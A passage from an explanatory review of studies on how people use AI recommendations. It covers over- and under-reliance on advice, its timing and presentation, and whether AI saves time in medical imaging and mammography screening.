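Right answers were lost both in the conversations and in people's final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. People then left the relevant conditions out of many of their final answers, which accounts for a further drop of more than 30 points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and the person added details later in only seven of those 16.

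The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a dangerous bleed around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A typical conversation mentioned about two conditions, and only 34% of the conditions mentioned across all conversations were relevant. People's final lists were slightly better, with 39% of conditions relevant.

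Simulated patients, played by a language model in place of the participants, named a relevant condition 61% of the time. This suggests that much of the problem came from how real people used the chatbots. It also means that developers could not have found the problem by testing the models alone or with simulated patients.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a smaller 2024 trial that had found a similar gap among doctors. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors.

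Later pooled results for clinicians are slightly more encouraging but very uncertain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined two studies that scored both diagnosis and treatment decisions, and found that assistance raised scores by 4.88 points (interval 0.65 to 9.12). But they estimated that a new study might find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. With so few studies, the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital.

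### What stronger models would change

As models improve, they will be better than people at more tasks. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, people will gain more from AI advice, but assisted people will less often outperform both unassisted people and the AI alone. In the worked example with three AIs, advice from the most accurate AI raised the person's accuracy by seven points but still left it 13 points below that AI's own accuracy.

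A very accurate AI makes few errors for a person to correct. Even someone who always knew when to take its advice would beat the 95% AI by only two percentage points. Someone who switched to wrong advice 20% of the time would have to accept at least 93% of the right advice they initially disagreed with to beat that AI, but only 43% to beat the 80% AI.

Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters varied the AI's accuracy but kept the task the same, so it is a useful check. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI were about as accurate as the AI. Those with the 85%-accurate AI were about 11 percentage points less accurate than it, and those with perfect recommendations were 15 points less accurate. The gains over unassisted recruiters were less regular, at about 3, 2 and 12 points respectively. The results therefore fit the prediction about synergy better than the prediction that augmentation grows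 steadily.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that people who misuse advice to some degree can achieve synergy only while the AI is too weak to replace them. If the person and the AI rely on much of the same information, the AI must also reach a minimum level of performance before it helps at all, and the range of AI performance that allows synergy narrows as they share more information. A doctor who has examined the patient would therefore remain useful for longer as AI improves than one who sees only the scan that the model sees.

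People may also correct a stronger AI less often, as the acceptance rule predicts. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this the "dominance trap". If people do this, the switching rates in the worked example would change with the AI's strength. People would accept more of a stronger AI's correct advice, but also more of its rare mistakes.

Better models could help in other ways, for example by indicating more usefully when they might be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which all the AIs were right 66% of the time, but some were much more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People with those AIs were more likely to achieve synergy. Suppose one AI has a 70% chance of being more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, and another has an 80% chance. The results imply that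 people would score about 2 points higher with the second AI, relative to the better of the AI and their own first answers.

The prediction of larger gains from AI assistance also assumes that people receive and use the information a model can provide, which did not happen in the chatbot trial. Bean and colleagues, who collected their data in 2024, expect newer models to have more medical knowledge but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation might help more than one that only had more medical knowledge.

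## Can people tell good recommendations from bad ones?

People can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues compared, people switched to right advice more often than to wrong advice, but they were still prone to rejecting right advice (under-reliance) and following wrong advice (over-reliance). Attempts to reduce one error often increase the other, because both come from the same decision about whether to follow the AI.

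### Two errors from one judgement

A person can avoid all over-reliance by ignoring every recommendation, and all under-reliance by following every one. A fall in one error is therefore an improvement only if the other hasn't risen too much. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two factors that determine both errors: sensitivity, which is how well someone tells right recommendations from wrong ones, and the criterion, which is how convincing a recommendation has to seem before they follow it.

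As before, let *r* be the rate of switching to right advice and *w* the rate of switching to wrong advice. Then:

- sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*);
- the criterion is *c* = −[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)] / 2.

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Someone with a sensitivity of 0 follows right and wrong advice equally often. People with a positive criterion lean towards rejecting advice, and people with a negative criterion lean towards following it.

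Suppose three people all have a sensitivity of 1 and differ only in their criterion. The last two columns show how many of 100 disagreements each person settles correctly.

| Criterion | Rejects right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct if the AI is right in 50 | Correct if the AI is right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.5) | 50% | 16% | 67 | 57 |
| Neutral (0) | 31% | 31% | 69 | 69 |
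| Trusting (−0.5) | 16% | 50% | 67 | 77 |

When the AI is right in half of the disagreements, the cautious person, who follows 33 of the 100 recommendations, is as accurate as the trusting person, who follows 67. An experiment that reported only accuracy would miss this difference. It could also miss a shift in people's answers. For example, two kinds of support might leave doctors equally accurate even though one makes them say "cancer" more often, so that they miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

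Only better sensitivity can reduce both errors at once, and sensitivity varies a lot between tasks. The last row below comes from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man.

| Task | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% | 28% | 0.06 | 0.55 |
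| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Face matching | 59% | 16% | 1.22 | 0.38 |

These values are approximate because each rate pools many people and cases. The criterion is positive in every row, so people who disagreed with the AI tended to keep their own answer. The differences in sensitivity are plausible, since most people can compare two faces fairly well but could hardly tell a fake hotel review from a real one, which gave them little basis for judging the AI's recommendation on reviews.

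### Advice shown later or on request

Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether delaying advice makes people rely on it less blindly. A face-recognition model labelled each pair of photographs a match or a mismatch, and was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers told participants that the AI could be wrong but not how often. Participants earned about £9 an hour, with a bonus for the top tenth.

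In the last experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of photographs without advice and 40 with the AI's verdict beside them. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, and the improvements did not differ significantly. When they answered first, people got 93.2% right, slightly more than the AI did alone.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance at the cost of more under-reliance. Their figures for this experiment suggest something different.

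| Share of all answers | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer without seeing the verdict | – | 1.9% |

Both measured error rates were lower with delayed advice, but the over-reliance rate left out wrong first answers that matched the AI's, because people who gave them never saw a verdict. With those answers included, 2.8% of answers in the delayed condition matched a wrong verdict, compared with 2.1% when the verdict appeared at once. On pairs that the AI got wrong, people were therefore wrong about 38% of the time with delayed advice and 28% with immediate advice. On pairs that the AI got right, they were wrong 4% of the time with delayed advice and 6% with immediate advice. Both differences were statistically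 significant.

Delayed advice brought people's final answers closer to the AI's, so there was a trade-off, but in the opposite direction. Agreement looks lower with delayed advice only if the comparison is limited to verdicts people saw, and in the delayed condition people saw only verdicts they had already disagreed with.

People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. Wrong verdicts therefore seem to have misled people on only two or three of every 100 such pairs when shown with the faces, compared with about 12 when shown after a disagreement. These estimates are rough because each person saw only about three wrong verdicts in each condition.

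The other two experiments let people ask for help. In one, 80 participants saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and could request it on the rest, which they did 27% of the time. They followed requested verdicts more often than automatic ones, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they did better than with automatic advice on pairs that the AI got wrong, and worse on pairs that it got right. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the advice was automatic or on request.

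In the remaining experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could also see how similar the AI rated the two faces. When this rating was available on request, people asked for it on 12% of pairs where the verdict was right and 20% of pairs where it was wrong, which suggests they had some sense of when the AI was wrong. After asking, they agreed with the AI less often. This made them less accurate when the AI was right. They were more accurate when it was wrong, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

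People who asked for the rating probably doubted the verdict already, so asking may not have changed their reliance. A fairer comparison is between people randomly assigned to always see the rating and those assigned to see it only on request. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. This result is less encouraging than that of Buçinca and colleagues, who found less over-reliance when they pooled advice on request with other forms of cognitive forcing.

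### Evidence that people follow too little

People often don't respond to advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, which is the clearest sign of under-reliance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested 377 US residents on 160 photographs of faces. The "DGP", or data-generating process, is the way the AI reaches its answers. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw whether the AI rated "over 21" or "under 21" more likely, and could then revise their estimate. They earned $6, plus a chance of another $6 that depended on the quality of one randomly chosen estimate.

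Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing the AI's verdict and 66.2% afterwards, counting an estimate above 50% as the answer "over 21". The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so accepting every verdict would have raised their accuracy by about ten more percentage points.

Participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases. This overstates how often they ignored the AI, because it agreed with their first answer in 62.5% of cases, giving them little reason to change it. But even if they made every revision after a disagreement, they still ignored the AI completely in at least 43% of disagreements.

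Revisions were also small on average when people were unsure. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at just under 50% raised their estimate by about 8 points after seeing an "over 21" verdict. The AI gave that verdict for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of people who were not. Someone who started at 45% and treated the verdict as independent evidence would multiply their odds, 0.45/0.55, by 0.83/0.30. That gives odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 69%, a rise of 24 points. Some of the gap between 8 and 24 points is reasonable, because the AI saw the same photograph and its verdict partly repeated what the person already knew.

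People changed their estimates more when the AI contradicted a firm view. Those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 3% to 32% after an "over 21" verdict, which still favoured "under 21".

Not knowing how accurate the AI was does not seem to explain why people under-relied on it. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right, overall and for each age group. The informed group left their estimates unchanged just as often as the uninformed group, and their final accuracy was almost identical (66.3% compared with 66.1%). However, the information barely changed what people believed about the AI's accuracy. When asked afterwards how often it had been right, the informed group guessed 68% on average and the uninformed group guessed 67%.

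Participants typically submitted their first estimate 4 seconds after the round began and their final one at 7 seconds. The longer they took between the two, the more likely they were to revise and the larger their revisions were. Kovach and colleagues warn against concluding that thinking longer makes people more open to advice, since someone who has decided to revise also needs time to choose a new number and move the slider. Time spent on the first estimate did not predict revision on its own.

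*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better use of better advisers. In two experiments, 89 people watched a cloud of dots for half a second and marked the direction in which some of the dots moved together. The other dots appeared and disappeared at random. Participants rated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. An answer within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as right. Participants learned the true direction after each case and earned more for being accurate.

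Each participant worked on 54 cases with each of seven advisers, which the researchers based on the participant's record. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Others differed only in confidence or in how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and one was equal to the participant in all these respects.

The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so it would have been sensible for participants to move about halfway towards the advisers' answers. Participants in the first experiment moved only 36% of the way. Their accuracy still rose from 42% to 51%, because an answer between two imperfect estimates is often closer to the truth than either one.

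The most accurate adviser raised participants' accuracy the most, by 16 points, but they also used it least well. They finished 6 points below the adviser's own accuracy and 12 points below the best score a statistical model could reach with the same information. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to people telling themselves too often that an adviser knows more in general but is wrong in this case.

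In the second experiment, participants learned their own accuracy and the adviser's before each set of cases. They moved 35% of the way toward the adviser's answer, almost the same as before, and with the most accurate adviser they still scored 10 points below the best possible result. This is stronger evidence than the age experiment that people can rely too little on an adviser even when they have good information about its accuracy, because these participants could correctly describe how the advisers differed.

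Zonca and colleagues found that participants did respond to the quality of advice. They moved their answers further towards those of more accurate advisers, and further when an adviser was unusually confident about a case, which was a real clue that the advice was good. They also moved further towards advisers who were more confident in general, even though those advisers were no more accurate.

This kind of under-reliance also occurs with advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even advisers described as good therefore had slightly less weight than people's own first estimates.

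### Evidence that people follow too much

Over-reliance is easier to find when the AI is often wrong or gives reasons for its wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-written reasons would help people judge predictions by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Participants saw a short description of the person and the model's prediction. Three quarters also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions for a flat $5 and learned after each one whether they were right.

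Explanations made no clear difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave none. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of statistical significance. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase reliance, possibly because the exaggerated language put people off.

Marusich and colleagues analysed the AI's right and wrong predictions separately to see why following the AI more had not made people more accurate. Without explanations, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, this difference shrank, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have shifted the criterion towards following the AI and reduced sensitivity. The researchers had not planned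 this analysis, so it needs repeating.

On yes/no questions, relying more on an AI that is usually right can still make people less accurate, if most of the extra predictions they follow are wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*, and a change to the interface makes people follow right predictions *a* percentage points more often and wrong ones *b* percentage points more often. Their accuracy then changes by *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b* percentage points. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, roughly as GPT-4o was on these tasks, accuracy stays level if *a* is 3 and *b* is 7, and falls if *b* is larger.

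Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers started timing decisions when the prediction appeared if there was no explanation, but only after the full explanation had appeared if there was one. Because the explanation appeared word by word, people had time to read most of it before timing began, so the measured delay understates the total time that explanations added. Individual times also varied widely in the persuasive groups.

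In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or made by AI. They were given guidance that supposedly came either from other people or from an AI, and it was right only half of the time. Among people with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among people with human guidance, general trust in others made no such difference.

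Guidance that is right half of the time on a yes/no question is no better than a coin toss, so following it lowers the accuracy of anyone who would do better than chance alone. For example, someone who unaided identifies 70% of synthetic faces and wrongly calls 30% of real ones synthetic has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.05. If they followed this guidance on a random 40% of the faces, their accuracy would fall from 70% to 62% and their sensitivity to 0.61. A favourable attitude to AI could therefore lower performance by leading people to follow such guidance, even if their own ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones is unchanged.

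Pearson and colleagues measured people's attitudes to AI instead of assigning them, and people who like AI may differ from others in ways that affect their accuracy, including their skill at the task. The guidance was also unusually poor, like that of Shaw and Nave's chatbot. The same favourable attitude might have helped people if the AI had been right 90% of the time.

### What favours each error

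People who are more confident in their own judgement are more likely to rely too little on AI advice. In the age experiment, people who were 10 points more confident in their first estimates gave the AI's verdict about 3 percentage points less weight, while those who thought the AI was 10 points more accurate gave it about 3 points more. Participants in the first dot experiment rated their chance of being right at 69% on average, when it was 46%, and the most overconfident discounted advice the most. In the second dot experiment, showing people their own record reduced their overconfidence but did not remove it.

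But confidence can also help people decide which advice to reject. In the face-matching experiment with delayed advice, people were more confident when they rejected a wrong verdict than when they rejected a right one. In the dot experiments, people whose confidence rose and fell with their accuracy made better use of advisers. They also answered faster when they were more confident, both before and after advice, though the article doesn't say when timing began. Overconfident people need help to judge their own answers better, because telling them to trust the AI in general would also make them follow its mistakes.

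The effect of presentation is harder to predict. People who have already committed to an answer tend to keep it, which makes them more likely to rely too little on the AI, and a fluent explanation can lead them to rely on it too much. Neither committing to an answer nor reading an explanation necessarily helps people see which recommendations are wrong. That ability improved most clearly in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a coloured line showed exactly where a wrong route crossed a wall.

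How often the AI errs affects both how people behave and how much harm each mistake does. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier face-matching experiments in which people followed more accurate systems more often, even when they weren't told how accurate the systems were. In another experiment, people followed the same system more often when they believed it was more accurate. People are therefore more likely to over-rely on a more reliable AI and under-rely on a less reliable one, as the acceptance rule predicts.

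When an AI is right 92.5% of the time, following its right verdicts one percentage point more often makes up for following its wrong ones about 12 points more often. Under-reliance therefore usually does more harm than over-reliance, unless the AI's rare mistakes are especially harmful. Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control, where they consider scepticism worth the extra time. But if the main danger is that an officer will repeat the AI's mistake, their results support showing the verdict at the same time as the faces, because people were then right more often in cases the AI got wrong.

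## Do recommendations save time?

A recommendation can save time by replacing some of a person's own thinking. But it also takes time to read, and when it contradicts what the person already thinks, they have to work out which is right. The evidence that recommendations save time is weaker than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

### When the AI agrees and when it disagrees

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured how much longer people take when the AI contradicts them. In their online experiment, 81 people read short descriptions of patients' symptoms and chose the most likely of three diagnoses. They then heard a synthetic voice recommend a diagnosis and explain why in two or three sentences, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance and, for each person, randomly chose four cases in which the AI would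 support the first answer and four in which it would contradict it.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average time to the final answer | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Average time estimated by a statistical model | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Change in confidence (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.96 | −0.09 |

Decisions took an estimated 1.82 times as long after the AI disagreed with the person as after it agreed (95% interval 1.64 to 2.02). The researchers chose the model behind this estimate because a few very long times affect it less. Harder cases cannot explain the difference, because the AI's disagreements were assigned at random. In real work they might, since a person and an AI probably disagree more often about difficult cases.

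Timing started only when the answer options reappeared, after the recording had finished and the participant had chosen to continue. The times therefore leave out the listening and any thinking done during it. They also leave out the time spent on the first answer, so they cannot show whether the advice saved time overall.

The more often the person and the AI disagree, the longer the final answer takes on average. If they disagree on a share *d* of cases, the average is 2.7(1 − *d*) + 6.0*d*, or 2.7 + 3.3*d* seconds. The person in the earlier example, who got 75 of 100 cases right working alone, disagreed with the three AIs on 35, 31 and 24 cases.

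| AI alone correct | Disagreements in 100 cases | Average time for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 3.9 seconds |
| 80% | 31 | 3.7 seconds |
| 95% | 24 | 3.5 seconds |

A much better AI saves this person less than half a second per case. Most of their disagreements with the best AI come from their own mistakes, and even a perfect AI would contradict them on the 25 cases they get wrong. The calculation assumes that people take as long to settle a disagreement with a good AI as with a poor one. They might settle it faster once they learned to trust the good one.

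In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people whether film reviews of almost 300 words were positive or negative, and showed them an AI's answer beside each review. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's answer, which matched the AI's 77%, 51% or 30% of the time. The 77% group did not take significantly longer than the group without a second opinion, but the other two groups did. All three had the same small amount of extra reading, so the disagreements probably caused the delay. The extra time did not make people significantly more accurate.

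### Working against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared advice-first and answer-first designs, with and without time pressure. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. They saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, then prescribed one medicine. Two medicines were valid for each alien. The one that treated more of the symptoms scored 1, the other scored 0.5, and invalid medicines scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and an invalid one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own.

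Some participants got no advice, some got it with the puzzle, and some got it after giving a first answer. The rest got a random mix of these three arrangements. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. People could still answer after the 60 seconds ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Seeing the advice first was faster than answering first, both without timers (48 seconds a puzzle against 65) and with them (39 against 56). But people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made the effect of time pressure harder to isolate. So in the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any.

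| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without timers** | | | |
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% |
| **With timers** | | | |
| No advice | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mix | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the groups with advice did not differ significantly in score, time or over-reliance. With timers, the advice-first group was 14 seconds faster than the answer-first group and over-relied more, but scored about the same. The advice-first group probably followed more of both the good and the bad advice.

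Advice-first did not clearly save time over having no advice. The differences of 10 seconds without timers and 3 seconds with them are small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. But people did earn points faster with advice-first. At these rates, someone working with timers for 20 minutes would earn about 14 points without advice, 17 with answer-first advice and 22 with advice-first.

The over-reliance figures need careful interpretation because Swaroop and colleagues also counted people who accepted the AI's recommendation of a second-best medicine. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were for second-best medicines. People who accepted one may have checked it, found it valid and stopped looking for a better option. In an emergency, accepting a treatment that works may be more sensible than searching for the best one.

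How often people saw advice also affected how long they spent on the puzzles that came with it. Without timers, people who got advice on only some puzzles spent 60 seconds on those puzzles, compared with 76 seconds for people who always got advice, and they over-relied on it more. With timers, the two groups took almost the same time and no longer differed in over-reliance.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may be worth the time for people who tend to over-rely on it. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who worked with timers by how much they over-relied. On hard puzzles, the half that over-relied more scored about 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. Over-reliance early in the session predicted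 over-reliance later, so a system could adapt to each person, but the researchers did not test one.

### Giving people longer to reconsider

If people follow wrong advice partly because they are in a hurry, more time should help. The evidence on time limits is mixed. For example, Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not make them consult the chatbot more. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the time allotted to each case. They suspected that people anchor on the AI's answer, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little.

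In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using facts such as past failures, absences and parents' jobs. After 15 practice cases with the answers revealed, they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. These were split into four blocks, in random order, with a time limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. People could not move on early. In each block, the researchers reversed two of the AI's correct predictions on moderately difficult cases to see whether people would notice the mistakes.

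People disagreed with these planted mistakes 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time did not make them disagree more in general. The trend was only just statistically significant, and it is based on few answers because each person saw only two planted mistakes at each time limit.

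The researchers encouraged people to trust the AI too much by describing it as 85% accurate. That was true of the practice cases, but only 58% of its predictions in the main part of the experiment were right. People who knew the AI's real accuracy might have questioned it sooner and gained less from the extra time.

People in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues could not move on early, so they lost no time by thinking. The same was true of the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested. If the 25 seconds had been optional, the effect might have been smaller, because people could have skipped them. The experiment also cannot show how much time people needed, although Rastogi and colleagues did record when people last clicked an answer. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available.

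In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a fixed amount of time could help more if it were divided according to the AI's confidence. Their policy gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence.

| Group | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
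| AI, 17.5 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time based on its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time based on its confidence, with the confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The policy did not significantly improve overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, extra time alone hardly helped, but people did better when they also saw the low confidence. No group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so seeing it may have produced the improvement on its own.

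On the cases where the AI was wrong and unsure, people without it were right 62% of the time, compared with only 38% for people who had the AI and the same 25 seconds. Lack of time therefore cannot explain most of the loss in accuracy from wrong advice in this experiment.

### Reading medical images

*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in ordinary clinical use, only three of them randomised. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. But the reductions largely disappeared when the researchers pooled studies that were similar enough to compare.

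| Time measured | Studies | Difference with AI, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a CT scan | 4 | −0.60 (−2.02 to 0.82) |
| Performing a colonoscopy | 5 | −0.04 (−0.76 to 0.67) |
| Completing the report on a suspected brain bleed | 3 | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.56) |

(Negative numbers mean that the work took less time with AI.)

The intervals include both large savings and large delays, so these results do not rule out an effect of AI on time. They do show that counting favourable studies overstates the evidence that AI saves time. Seventeen of the studies did not explain how they obtained their times, and more than half of the 48 had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

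The studies also measured different kinds of time. In one, the AI moved suspected brain bleeds to the front of the queue, and the typical time before a doctor interpreted the scan fell from about eight and a half hours to 19 minutes. The shorter wait could matter a great deal to a patient, but it does not mean that the doctor read the scan faster. In another, the wait fell from about 16 minutes to 12, while the reading time rose from about 5 minutes to 6, an increase that could be due to chance.

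Advice seems more likely to save reading time when finding the problem takes a long search. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), doctors looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and AI cut their average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. By contrast, in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (2022), the median reading time for chest X-rays rose from 14 seconds to 19 after radiologists began using AI. When a reading takes only 14 seconds, even a brief look at the AI's output makes it noticeably longer. However, the X-ray study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have slowed the radiologists down.

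The time saved can also depend on whether the image shows cancer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) reports an experiment in Singapore in which AI saved an average of 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with it. Radiologists may have found it easier to finish when neither they nor the AI saw anything suspicious.

Figures from Germany's breast screening programme fit this explanation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a median reading time of 16 seconds when the AI had labelled a mammogram normal, 30 seconds when it had given no label, and 99 seconds in "safety-net" cases, where the AI warned a radiologist about a mammogram they had judged normal. Some of these differences would exist without AI, because clearly normal images are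 quicker to read. The programme timed only readings done with AI, so the figures cannot show how much time the AI saved.

### Saving the second reading

AI can save far more time by reducing the number of radiologists who read some mammograms than by making each reading a little faster. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

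In the MASAI mammography trial, radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%, but held 65 more meetings to settle difficult cases, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. The trial counted readings and did not time them, despite the article's title. At an earlier stage, when the AI group had needed 46,345 readings and the control group 83,231, the researchers estimated that the difference would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 readings an hour, Springer Medicine reports.

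That estimate assumes that a reading takes equally long with and without AI. The saving would disappear if each reading with AI took about 1.8 times as long (83,231 divided by 46,345). On chest X-rays the slowdown was smaller, from 14 seconds to 19, or about 1.4 times as long. The remaining readings may be harder on average, since the riskiest mammograms still get two, but AI very probably saved a good deal of time in the trial.

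The saving would be worth little if radiologists missed more cancers. The latest results therefore cover cancers diagnosed after a screening had found nothing, within two years or before the next screening (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
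| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the counts behind the first row: 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers ruled out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, which was their aim. The trial is therefore strong evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing more cancers. It tested the sorting and the marks together, so it cannot show whether the marks made any single reading faster.

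*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviews other ways of using AI, which save different amounts of work. Showing the AI's marks beside the image leaves the number of readings unchanged. Replacing the second radiologist with AI typically halves the number of readings but can also create more disagreements for other doctors to settle. In the studies reviewed, the number of these arbitrations ranged from about a fifth lower than before to four times as high.

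An arbitration can take much longer than a reading. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), AI reduced the number of readings from 91,204 to 45,602 but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings, a simple calculation gives a saving of about 34%, less than the 40% the study reports. The AI also could not be used for almost 9% of cases, which would still need two radiologists.

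A screening programme can choose how much work to save by changing the risk score at which a mammogram gets a second reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) does not average the savings from different programmes, because the average would depend more on those choices than on the AI's abilities.

### Measuring response time

A few very long times can distort an average. In the self-diagnosis experiment, seven of the 648 final answers took more than 30 seconds, and the longest took 172, probably because the participant had looked away from the screen. That one answer would add half a second to the average of whichever group it belonged to, the agreements or the disagreements.

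The median, the time that half of the answers fall below, is less sensitive to such delays, but it can understate real savings. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI reduced the median reading time from 6 seconds to 3 and the mean from 28 to 9.5. The fall in the mean amounts to about five hours over 1,000 images. A hospital would see most of that saving only if the longest times came from difficult images rather than interruptions.

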